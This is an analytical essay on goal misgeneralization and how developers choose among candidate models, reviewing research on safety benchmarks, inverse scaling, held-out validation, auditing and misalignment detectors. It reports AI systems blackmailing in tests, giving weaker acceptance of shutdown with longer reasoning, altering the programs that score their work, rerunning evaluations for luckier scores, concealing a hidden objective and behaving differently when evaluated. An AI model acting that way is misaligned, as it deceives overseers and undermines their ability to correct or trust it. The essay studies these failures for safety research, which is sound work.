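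The same issue affects how to interpret the newer results. A model that learned to imitate an admirable AI character might do well on both blackmail tests and health questions but still fail where the character in its training stories would have made a mistake. The breadth of OpenAI's 53 tests makes a simple proxy less likely, but breadth matters less than how many of the tests would penalize the particular proxy a model might have learned.

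Clymer and colleagues also tried to separate a wrong preference from a lack of ability. They defined a measure called elicitation:

elicitation = S / T,

where S is the accuracy on the test dataset after fine-tuning on the original dataset, and T is the best accuracy they could reach by fine-tuning on data like the test data. For example, if S is 45% and T is 90%, elicitation is 0.5. The model could learn to make the right judgements from a few hundred examples, so inability is a poor explanation for its low accuracy. Shah and colleagues used a similar idea when they counted a model as capable if a little extra tuning would make it do the task well.

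T has a weakness as a measure because fine-tuning on the test data can teach a model a new skill or a new shortcut. In the sycophancy datasets, the right answers correlated perfectly with certain prompts, so a model could reach a high T just by recognizing those prompts. Clymer and colleagues therefore calculated T on versions of the data without the prompts.

The 15 most difficult shifts became a benchmark for comparing fine-tuning methods. Techniques that used the model's internal representations did better than standard fine-tuning, but were still near or below chance on 6 of the 15. The models are very old, so these figures are weak evidence about the accuracy of current models.

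### Changing which behaviour a model expresses

Training may also change when a model uses its existing behaviours, but not the behaviours themselves. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes this possibility with a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately build to have a particular flaw. The paper treats a language model as a mixture of policies, each with its own way of responding to a situation. Further training can then change the weight of each policy without changing the policies.

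The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning to create a model that approximated such a mixture. They then applied reinforcement learning, which favoured whichever policies earned the most reward on the training data. The questions had one of two formatting tags but were otherwise identical. Training on questions with either tag reduced performance on those with the other tag to zero.

A simple mixture shows how this can happen. Suppose policy 1 answers correctly only when it sees tag A, and policy 2 only when it sees tag B. If the model follows policy 1 with probability w, then

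accuracy with tag A = w and accuracy with tag B = 1 − w.

At the start, w might be 0.5, so the model gets half the questions right with either tag. Training with tag A rewards policy 1 and pushes w towards 1. Checkpoints with 70%, 90% and 100% accuracy on tag A would have 30%, 10% and 0% on tag B. This is a perfect inverse correlation, so a developer who picked the checkpoint with the best validation score would get the worst one for tag B. The model retains the ability to answer correctly with tag B, since policy 2 is still there with almost no weight.

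The researchers describe their construction as deliberately simple and accept that natural failures may look different. They use the same mechanism to illustrate how training might fail to carry over to tasks it didn't cover or to a different time. For example, a model could behave one way when the date in a prompt falls within its training period and another way when the date is later.

Ordinary models show hints of something similar. Kutasov and colleagues changed the name of the AI in a research-sabotage scenario and found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the name was not Claude. They suggest that the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Some of its good behaviour therefore seems to depend on playing the character called Claude. Models also answered differently when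 asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Either a mixture of policies or a single policy that is sensitive to names would explain these results.

### Do the scores rank models?

Most of these studies compare training methods, with one or a few models for each. They show that good behaviour carries over better with some methods than with others. But a developer choosing among twenty models trained with the same method needs to know whether the one with the best test score will also behave best in unfamiliar situations. None of the studies compares how many such models, all with equal test scores, behave in those situations.

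Jagadeesh and colleagues compared how OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 ranked on many alignment tests, including tests for cheating, deception, factual errors and excessive agreement with users. The average rank correlation between two tests was only 0.107. This is higher than chance would produce, so the tests have something in common, but it is a very weak basis for choosing a model. If scores followed a normal distribution, the model that did better on one test would also do better on another about 54% of the time.

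Scores on some pairs of tests were much more closely correlated. The combined score for beneficial traits had a rank correlation of 0.84 with a test of deception and 0.85 with a test of factual accuracy. At a correlation of 0.85, for about 83% of pairs of models, the one that does better on one test would also do better on the other. Across the other alignment tests, however, the combined score's average correlation was 0.25. A developer may therefore be able to predict one kind of behaviour from a related test, but not good behaviour in general. Part of any such correlation may reflect differences in capability between older and newer models.

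Kutasov and colleagues plotted many experimental models by their scores on the blackmail test and on open-ended questions about Claude's values. Models that did better on one generally did better on the other. But the models had trained on different amounts of text about the constitution, and more text improved both scores. As in the hypothetical pool of barely trained and skilled agents, the two scores could correlate strongly even if one were useless for choosing models that do well on the other when all have had equal amounts of training.

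The closest thing to a real selection experiment is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. The agents tried many methods for each kind and ranked them on three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method scored zero if even one benchmark did not improve.

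For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Models that scored higher on the agents' benchmarks also tended to do better in an audit where another AI invented new scenarios in multi-turn conversations. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Selecting by several different tests therefore worked much better than selecting by one.

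However, the top-ranked method could beat the untrained model and still do worse on the unseen benchmark than the method in tenth place, so this comparison is a weak test for model selection. Chen and colleagues also note that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is likely to overstate how good the method is. In 26 of the 1,601 attempts, an agent evaluated the same method again in the hope of a luckier result, and one of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard.

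A test becomes even less useful for ranking once every candidate passes it. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people in up to 96% of cases. The test no longer distinguishes the newer models, even though Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas and later models were not.

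## Do more capable models also have goals that generalize better?

The newest Claude models are far more capable than Claude Opus 4, and they have also stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's test. But Anthropic changed its alignment training over the same period, so greater capability may not explain the improvement. "Accuracy on the Line" found a linear correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across models of very different skill, which may mostly reflect how skill carries over to new data. If so, a developer who picks the most capable model would be selecting for skill, whatever goal the model pursues.

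### How skill can hide a worse goal

On a distinguishing input, a model succeeds only if it aims at the intended goal and is skilled enough to reach it. Let c be the probability that it can carry out what it aims at, and g the probability that it aims at the intended goal and not at the proxy. If the two are independent,

success rate = c · g and rate of competently pursuing the proxy = c · (1 − g).

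Suppose an older model has c = 0.6 and g = 0.9, and a newer one has c = 0.95 and g = 0.7. The newer model looks better aligned because it succeeds in about 67% of cases, compared with 54% for the older one, but it also competently pursues the proxy in about 29% of cases, compared with 6%. A safety score that improves with capability is weak evidence of better goals unless the test measures g separately from c.

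### Safety benchmarks and a capability score

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the twelve scores that varies most across models, which is called the first principal component. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC₁ is the list of weights, then

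capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in models' scores on the twelve benchmarks. For example, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

The table gives the rank correlation between the capability score and some of the safety benchmarks. Ren and colleagues reversed scales where necessary so that a higher benchmark score always means a safer model. A negative correlation means more capable models did worse.

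| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | gives good answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | treats groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | resists prompts written to get round its refusals | −0.31 |
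| MACHIAVELLI | avoids harmful choices in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, two ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. By that standard, the benchmarks in the top three rows are effectively capability tests. Ren and colleagues conclude the same about around half of the safety benchmarks they examined, and they use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

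The last row has little to do with goals, because a model that knows more biology scores worse by design. The sycophancy and MACHIAVELLI results are more relevant. Ren and colleagues suggest that these two benchmarks test what a model tends to do, while ETHICS tests what it knows about morality. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each benchmark, but it fits their data: the more capable models knew more about ethics and flattered users more. The correlation for sycophancy was almost the same in base models (−0.66), which have had no chat training, so training on human preferences can't fully explain it.

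These figures are imprecise because they come from only 26 models. If the models were independent, the true correlation for MACHIAVELLI could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.75 and −0.1. Several of the models come from the same families, so the plausible range is probably wider.

Ren and colleagues go further and list the distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralization among the "dubious intuitive arguments" for alignment research. Their data don't support this further claim. A test of which answers people prefer contains few inputs that distinguish an intended goal from a proxy, so its scores would correlate with capability whether or not goals generalize separately from capabilities. They partly concede this, writing that if dangerous edge cases persist as capabilities grow, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them.

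Their results on calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) depended heavily on the choice of measure. The Brier score, a common measure that also improves when a model simply gets more answers right, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy. The correlation fell to 0.20 when they used a measure without that component. A test of goals also needs to separate out capability, for instance by counting only the trials in which the model competently achieved something. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in effect when they also scored agents under the proxy goal.

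The chat models in this analysis date from 2024 or earlier. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' much more recent comparison of OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, the average rank correlation between alignment tests was only 0.107. If capability raised every score equally strongly and nothing else linked the tests, each test would have a correlation of about 0.33 with capability, which is a rough upper limit for a uniform effect of this kind. The average could also be low because capability strongly raised some scores and lowered others, as in the table above.

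### When better language models did worse

A language model's in-distribution objective is to predict text, and larger models do this better. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023, *Inverse Scaling*) ran a public contest to find tasks on which models that predict text better do worse. They received 99 submissions, tested them on models whose training compute differed by a factor of about 100,000, and awarded prizes to eleven. People found most of the winning tasks easy.

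One of the tasks, Hindsight Neglect, closely resembles a goal misgeneralization experiment. The prompt contains ten examples of bets, each correctly labeled as a right or wrong decision. In all ten examples, the good bets happened to be the ones that won. The model then has to judge a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, which the bettor won. The expected result is a loss of $46.70, so taking the bet was a mistake, but a model that learned to judge by outcomes will approve of it. Small models guessed, while larger ones followed the outcome and were wrong more often than random guessing would be.

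In Sig Figs, another winner, models must round a number such as 93786.33378597 to two significant digits. The choices are 94000 and 93786.33, and many of the larger models chose the second, which is rounded to two decimal places. McKenzie and colleagues describe this as a form of goal misgeneralization, since the models competently did a similar task instead of the one requested.

With two answer choices, a model that guesses whenever it lacks the skill has an accuracy of

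(1 − c)/2 + c · g.

If a model always does the wrong task (g = 0), raising c from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers accuracy from 40% to 5%. If an even larger model identifies the intended task (g = 1), accuracy rises to 95%.

*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM soon after the contest. The largest version of PaLM had about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, accuracy fell with size and then rose, and on the last it rose throughout. Wei and colleagues propose that medium-sized models can do only an easier "distractor task", while the largest can ignore it and do the real one. They didn't test this explanation directly. Adding one worked example to the prompt removed the steady decline on the remaining four tasks.

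The recovery was incomplete. On several of the six tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest. GPT-4 performed well on Hindsight Neglect but did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, which asks for altered versions of famous phrases. By contrast, larger models at first became better at copying or capitalizing a sentence, then got worse once they were capable enough to obey commands hidden inside it. A developer extrapolating from small models could therefore have wrongly predicted either improvement or decline.

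Inverse scaling still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do worse on 3.9% of problems in a science and mathematics benchmark and 11.3% of those in BoolQ, a reading test. In the Llama family, models with 2 to 13 billion parameters got 48% to 68% of such problems right, while those with 70 to 405 billion got 41% to 54%. Selecting problems on which larger models fail makes the difference look bigger than it would in a fresh sample, but the pattern also appeared in the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. These are ordinary questions with right answers, so the result is more about capability than goals.

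### Giving the same model more time to think

Comparisons between models mix the effects of capability with those of differences in training. Varying how long a single model reasons before answering avoids that problem. Longer reasoning usually improves results, but Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks where it doesn't.

In one task, models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with actual grades. Claude Opus 4 started with the sensible assumption that study mattered most, but with more reasoning it gave less weight to study and more to spurious features such as sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Showing it a few examples of students with their grades largely fixed this.

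Gema and colleagues also asked models multiple-choice questions about being switched off, such as whether they would accept being unplugged in favour of a better assistant. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose slightly for OpenAI's o3, from 72% to 76%, and stayed at about 71% for DeepSeek R1.

The result for Sonnet 4 is less alarming because Gema and colleagues chose this task from fifteen safety tests for its clear trends, and most of the others showed flat or noisy results. The answers are also only stated preferences, and Sonnet 4 often questioned whether the preference was real. Still, the experiment held each model's training fixed, and the effect of extra reasoning differed between models. This is evidence against a general rule that more capable reasoning makes a model's goals better,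 or that it makes them worse.

### Better plans for the wrong goal

If a planner rates outcomes wrongly, as in Ngo and colleagues' example, better predictions make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. Whether this does harm on average depends on how often that goal conflicts with the intended one. Suppose a kitchen robot that empties the sink earns 1 point when the sink holds the dirty dishes and loses L points when it ruins a watch instead. If a share q of kitchens are of the second kind, and the robot earns nothing when it fails to carry out its plan, its average score is

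c · (1 − q − qL).

With L = 9, the bracket is positive when q is below 10% and negative when q is above 10%. At q = 1%, raising c from 0.6 to 0.95 improves the score from 0.54 to about 0.86. At q = 20%, the same increase in skill lowers the score from −0.60 to −0.95. A developer who tested in the first set of homes would choose the most skilled robot, which would do the most damage in the second set.

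The example assumes the ratings stay wrong as the predictions improve. In a single network trained on everything at once, a better understanding of the world could also improve the ratings. Alignment researchers disagree about how likely that is.

### The case that alignment generalizes further

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues that judging outcomes is easier than bringing them about. Millidge's evidence is that reward models are often much smaller and easier to train than the abilities they guide. A reward model may be only a small network, or even a single linear layer, on top of a language model that does most of the computation.

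People can have preferences about things far beyond their abilities. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the dispute, gives the example of engineered plagues. He doesn't know how to make one, but he firmly opposes anyone doing so. An AI system that learned such preferences could apply them to plans that no human could have devised. Human writing is also full of judgements about right and wrong that a language model can learn from.

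A model can predict what people want without having that as its goal. In Ren and colleagues' data, more capable models scored higher on the ETHICS benchmark but were also more sycophantic. A reward model that is easy to train may also have learned something other than what its designers intended. Clymer and colleagues, for example, found reward models that gave higher scores to probable text. A reward model's small final layer relies on everything the large model beneath it has learned, so the layer's size is weak evidence of how hard the judgement is.

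A defender could answer that these are failures of old models, and that developers can now train on the reasons behind good behaviour. Anthropic's success with ethical advice gives some support to this, since the good behaviour carried over to situations quite unlike the training conversations. This shows that good behaviour can generalize widely, but not that it generalizes further than skill does.

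### The case that capability generalizes further

Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, expects the opposite. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, because those lessons work almost everywhere. Soares compares this to a well that attracts a system from many starting points. But good planning works for nearly any goal, so the well has "a free parameter", which is what the system is optimizing for. Nothing comparable pulls the system toward the goal its designers intended.

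Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Byrnes quotes, says that when a system holds a false belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and training can correct it. A wrong goal that fits the training cases causes no such error. If the kitchen robot misjudges how slippery a plate is, the plate breaks, and the robot can work out what went wrong and adjust its grip. But if it washes a watch because it aims to empty the sink, the result is what it planned, so it has no failed prediction to learn from. Even a robot that examined its own goals would have to judge them by the goals it already has.

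Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Soares expects AI systems to go through a similar change, a "sharp left turn" in which their abilities extend far beyond training and their good behaviour breaks down. He also expects capable systems to realize that being switched off would interfere with almost any goal, and this realization would work against training them to accept being switched off.

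The analogy with evolution is imperfect because developers can describe a goal to a language model and question it about its motives, while natural selection had no way of doing either with early humans. Other writers whom Byrnes discusses reply that humanity hasn't done badly by the standard of genetic fitness, since most people still want children and the species hasn't died out. Soares grants that people have a better chance than natural selection did, but thinks current proposals are inadequate.

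Byrnes also finds evolution a poor match for AI training and prefers the analogy of a fictional designer who gives humans sensible drives, such as a taste for sugar, and tests them in prehistoric Africa. When the designer returns 100,000 years later, people have the same drives but have created ice cream, video games and birth control. The capable system itself caused this distribution shift by using its intelligence to create new situations, so no fixed set of tests could have covered them all in advance.

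Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement is about autonomy. The optimists mostly imagine people checking an AI system's work as it discovers new options, so that they can correct it. The pessimists imagine a system that generates ideas, discards the bad ones and builds on the rest without help. Byrnes leans towards pessimism about the second case but is unsure, and thinks the optimists' picture fairly describes how people used AI models in early 2025. That picture applies less as people hand over more of their research and planning.

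### What evidence would favour each side

High scores on moral questions would not change the mind of Soares, who predicted that AI systems would achieve them. Soares would reconsider if researchers gained a technical understanding of intelligence that undermined the theory, or if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, but can't specify these thresholds precisely. Soares admits that most of the evidence available in advance has already arrived, so sceptics may remain sceptical until it is too late. Byrnes similarly holds that evidence from models that can't yet learn autonomously and without limit can't resolve the question. This makes the pessimists' claim about the far future hard to test, but developers can already look for consequences of the mechanism behind it.

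Researchers could give models of different capability the same alignment training, then measure c and g separately on distinguishing inputs increasingly unlike that training. The optimists' view would gain support if g stayed high even where c began to fall, because models would still be aiming at the right thing in situations too hard for them. It would gain more if g also rose with capability. The pessimists' view would gain support if c stayed high while g fell, especially if g fell fastest in the most capable models. If g varied between models but not with capability, choosing the most capable candidate would not make good goals more or less likely.

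A high g would be harder to interpret in a very capable model, because the model may recognize that it is being tested. Ngo and colleagues describe an early case with digital organisms, which are small programs that evolve inside a computer. The organisms evolved to recognize when researchers were evaluating them, stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation, and resumed it afterwards.

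## How else can one choose among candidate models?

If neither the validation score nor general capability shows which candidate has the intended goal, the developer needs other evidence. The easiest place to look for it is the training data.

### Holding out a whole domain

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation is stricter than ordinary validation because it holds back an entire domain, or source of training data. For example, a developer with data from four homes trains a robot on three, tests it on the fourth, and repeats this until each home has been the test. The developer does this for each choice of hyperparameters, then trains a new robot on all four homes using the hyperparameters with the best average score. This method assumes that the training homes and any future home come from the same larger population of homes.

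Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared this rule with ordinary validation and with an "oracle", which selects models using labelled data from the test domain. To keep the oracle from amounting to training on the test domain, they limited each method to 20 evaluations there, one per hyperparameter setting, and scored only the final checkpoint. The table shows the resulting OOD accuracies. In Colored MNIST, the relation between a handwritten digit's colour and the right answer changes between domains, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. IRM is invariant risk minimization, the method that looks for stable features.

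| Selection rule | Standard training, seven datasets | Standard training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 67.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one domain out | 63.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

Leaving a domain out for validation did worse than ordinary validation by 3.2 points on average, but Colored MNIST accounts for about 2.5 of those points. That dataset has only three domains. One is reserved for the final test and another is held out for validation, so each trial model trains on a single domain and cannot learn that the colours are unreliable.

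The last column matters more for someone choosing among candidates. Each search produced 20 models, and the oracle picked some that were far better than those ordinary validation picked. On this dataset, IRM looks no better than standard training under ordinary validation, but it leads by almost 12 points when the oracle is used instead. This is why Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a training method incomplete until its inventors say how to select among the models it produces.

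Leave-one-domain-out has two weaknesses when the candidates differ in their goals. First, it can expose a proxy only if the proxy fails in one of the held-out domains. If the sink held all the dirty dishes in all four homes, the sink-emptying robot would pass every time. Second, it rates hyperparameters, and the developer then uses the chosen ones to train a new robot to deploy. If the random seed decides which goal a model learns, as it partly did for the agents trained to reach a yellow line, a good rating doesn't carry over to the new robot, which may have learned a different goal.

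The oracle avoids both problems, as long as the labelled data include distinguishing inputs. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't accept it as a fair way to compare methods, because it uses the test domain. But a developer choosing a model to deploy can use data from that domain, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons in practice would be to collect a few labelled cartoons.

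### Agreement between models

Labels for new conditions can be expensive, but unlabelled examples are often plentiful. *Agreement-on-the-Line* describes how to use them. For any two models h and h′,

agreement(h, h′) = share of inputs x for which h(x) = h′(x),

and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate it. The researchers measured agreement for many pairs of neural networks, both ID and OOD, and plotted the results on the probit scale. Where the networks' accuracies fell on a line, their agreements did too, usually with nearly the same slope and offset. Where accuracy had no clear line, agreement had none either.

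| Shift | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slopes (accuracy, agreement) | Mean error of estimated OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.95, 0.95 | 1.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.83, 0.87 | 1.5 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 (rebuilt test set) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.77, 0.84 | 3.9 points |
| Wildlife cameras, new places | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.70, 0.41 | 5.0 points |
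| Tumour images, new hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.37, 0.38 | 5.5 points |

A developer can therefore check for a line in the agreements first and choose by ID accuracy only if there is one. The last column comes from a further step, which estimates each model's OOD accuracy. If the two lines have the same slope a and the same offset, then for any pair of models

average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + a · (average ID accuracy − ID agreement),

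with every quantity on the probit scale. Three or more models give enough of these equations to solve for each model separately. The method also works with checkpoints saved during a single training run, where the average error was 2.2 points on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 3.6 on the rebuilt ImageNet. Even the smaller errors are too large to rank twenty near-equal models, so the method is more useful for deciding whether to trust the validation score than for replacing it.

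The matching slopes have been observed in neural networks, but the researchers found that they don't hold for other kinds of model, such as random forests. The researchers also left shifts with inverse correlations, the kind a proxy can produce, for future work.

If the cow detectors are a pool of networks that all rely only on grass, their accuracy falls from about 93% to about 7% when the new photographs reverse the link between cows and grass. But they agree with one another exactly as often as before, because they all make the same mistakes. The agreement line then has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, and the formula gives an estimated OOD accuracy of 93%.

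If the pool contained both kinds of detector, the developer could at least tell that the candidates had learned different rules. A detector that uses only shape and one that uses only grass agree on about 80% of the original photographs and 20% of the new ones, while two detectors of the same kind agree equally often on both sets. The points for mixed pairs would therefore fall far below the others. The developer would still need labels to find out which rule was right.

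### Training models to disagree

Ordinary training may not produce such a mixed pool, since all the candidates can learn the same proxy. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn try to create one deliberately. They give a network several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own predictions, and minimize roughly

error of every head on the labelled data + λ · dependence between the heads on unlabelled OOD data.

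The method measures dependence by mutual information, which is how much one head's answers help predict another's. It aims to make the heads independent, because two heads that always gave opposite answers would predict each other perfectly. A further term keeps each head from giving nearly everything the same label. With the cow photographs, one head might rely on shape and another on grass, although both fit the training labels. In the second stage, a person labels a few of the inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the developer keeps the head that gets them right. The approach can work even when the spurious feature predicts every training label perfectly, in which case the validation score is no help.

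The diversity loss that Teney and colleagues used on the tumour images belongs to the same family but doesn't need unlabelled OOD data.

Labelling only the inputs where the candidates disagree greatly reduces the number of labels the developer needs. Suppose the better of two heads is right on 90% of their disagreements. One label then identifies the better head 90% of the time, a majority of three labels 97% of the time, and a majority of five 99% of the time. If the labels are less reliable and favour the better head on only 70% of disagreements, the developer needs 15 for a 95% chance of identifying it. Comparing average scores on random training-like inputs could take over a million tests when one input in a thousand distinguishes the goals.

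For a kitchen robot, the unlabelled data might be recordings of many homes, and the heads would be controllers that do equally well in the training kitchens. The method depends on some of those homes having plates outside the sink. If none do, the heads have to differ in some other way, such as one handling pans first and the other plates, while both still empty the sink. Two heads also can't cover every goal that fits the training data, so each may have learned a different proxy. The developer would then choose whichever did less harm in the labelled cases, without knowing that neither had learned the intended goal.

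Labelling can also fail. Friedl and colleagues give the example of code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. An honest model and a model that simulates the engineer disagree on exactly those programs. The engineer could use the disagreement to find the right inputs to label, but would label them wrongly and choose the model that simulates the engineer.

### Tests for named proxies

When developers suspect a particular proxy, they can write test inputs that distinguish it from the intended goal. They usually sort test examples into groups by the right answer and the suspected feature, such as cows on grass, cows on beaches, other animals on grass and other animals on beaches. They then score each model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst, so a rare group counts as much as a common one.

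This is very efficient for the two kitchen controllers with validation scores of 95% and 96%. In twenty kitchens with the plates on the table, the controller that looks for dirty dishes should succeed in about 18, and the one that empties the sink should fail in all of them. A random sample would need about 3,000 kitchens to be likely to include one such kitchen.

A good result on one such test may not predict a good result on another, however. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compares published results for 22 training methods on several benchmarks of this kind. The best method on Waterbirds was the second-worst on NICO++, a collection of photographs of objects in different contexts, and across methods the scores on the two were negatively correlated. The methods' scores varied about equally on both, so the disagreement didn't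 arise because one benchmark had become too easy.

Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark. Standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods must get different scores, and the benchmark must rank methods much as other benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty do. ImageNetBG, which tests reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three. A model trained the standard way does about equally well on all the benchmark's groups, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 percentage points between them, so there is no real worst group to score.

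To say which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature:

K = log [ P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | standard model) ].

The reweighted model is trained with more weight on the smaller groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. K is high if this makes the right answers in the worst group much more probable. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and NICO++ has −0.47, so reliance on a spurious feature is a large part of the difficulty in Waterbirds but apparently not in NICO++. This helps explain why methods rank so differently on the two datasets.

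Bell and colleagues advise developers to calculate K for their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K, and use the method that does best on that benchmark. On five of eight datasets, this matched or beat the worst-group accuracy from choosing by average performance, whether over all benchmarks or only the valid ones. Compared with averaging over all benchmarks, the mean improvement was only about a third of a point, and results ranged from 2.2 points better to 3.6 points worse.

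These comparisons are of training methods rather than finished models, but they are a reason not to treat resistance to proxies as a single trait. An agent that passes a test of whether it follows the wrong guide may still run past the coin. K also requires group labels, so somebody must already have thought of the feature. A worst-group score covers only the listed groups. If the robot's real proxy were "load whatever is wet", a test that only moved dry plates from the sink to the table could miss or misdescribe it.

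### Looking inside the model

A test result doesn't show why a model behaved as it did. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that one agent may fail a test by mistake and another on purpose, so the same record of actions can be innocent in one case and deceptive in the other. Some records are clearer, such as examples collected by the evaluation group METR in which agents altered the program that scored their work and could later report that this was against the instructions.

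Examining a model's internal computations might settle the ambiguous cases, or even reveal a proxy before it causes any bad behaviour. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the alignment research organization ARC, considers a system that chooses actions by predicting what its sensors will show. Good readings can come from a good outcome or from tampering with the sensors. The model would predict them through a different mechanism in each case, and ARC hopes to use that difference. A developer who could detect an unusual mechanism could reject the action without recognizing tampering from the readings. This would address underspecification, since two models with identical validation scores could still reach them by different mechanisms. However, this is still a research direction, and a developer cannot yet apply it to twenty candidates.

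Auditing is further along. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting their errors, and to conceal this. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data identified the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much examining the model's internals helped, because searching the training data also helped greatly. The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas a developer auditing an ordinary candidate doesn't know whether to keep looking.

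Evidence from a model's internals may also fail to persuade people. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that a company is unlikely to take drastic and expensive steps because of such evidence, and that it may be more useful for finding bad behaviour that anyone can recognize. This matters less for model selection. Shutting down a project requires strong evidence, but even a weak signal is worth using to choose between candidates with equal scores, because picking one over the other gives up almost nothing.

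Even a weak signal has to be related to the goal. Internal measurements usually need a behavioural test before anyone knows what they mean, as was the case with the basins that separated the 100 BERT models.

### Choosing with a test or training on it

Suppose a developer now has a reasonably good test for the wrong goal. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that it matters a great deal whether the developer uses it for training or only for selection. In its example, 10% of the models that a developer knows how to train are aligned, 90% of aligned models pass the test, and 10% of misaligned ones do. If the developer trains models without using the test and discards each one that fails, Bayes' rule gives the odds for the first model to pass:

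(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1,

a 50% chance that it is aligned. On average, it takes between five and six attempts to get a pass. If the developer instead adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, and a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass, then nearly every model will pass and the chance stays at about 10%.

The benefit shrinks quickly when aligned models are rarer and the test is weaker. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the others, selecting a model that passes raises the chance that it is aligned to about 2%. Using several tests helps if their errors are independent. A second such test, as good as the first, would raise the 50% to 90%. But the errors aren't independent if both tests overlook the same proxy.

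One reader objected that the attempts aren't independent either. If alignment is easy, many training ideas may work, and if it's hard, perhaps none will. In an extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance, and a model that passes after two failures has about a 1% chance. The failures are evidence that alignment is hard, in which case a pass is probably false. The same reasoning applies to twenty models that differ only in their seeds, if they are likely to have learned the same goal.

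OpenAI recently rejected a model in this way. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), it had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reports that the problem was deceptive behaviour. The model was meant to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, so OpenAI gave up a gain in capability because of alignment tests. In November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which met the standard. How much reassurance that provides depends partly on whether the successor's training used the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra had failed.

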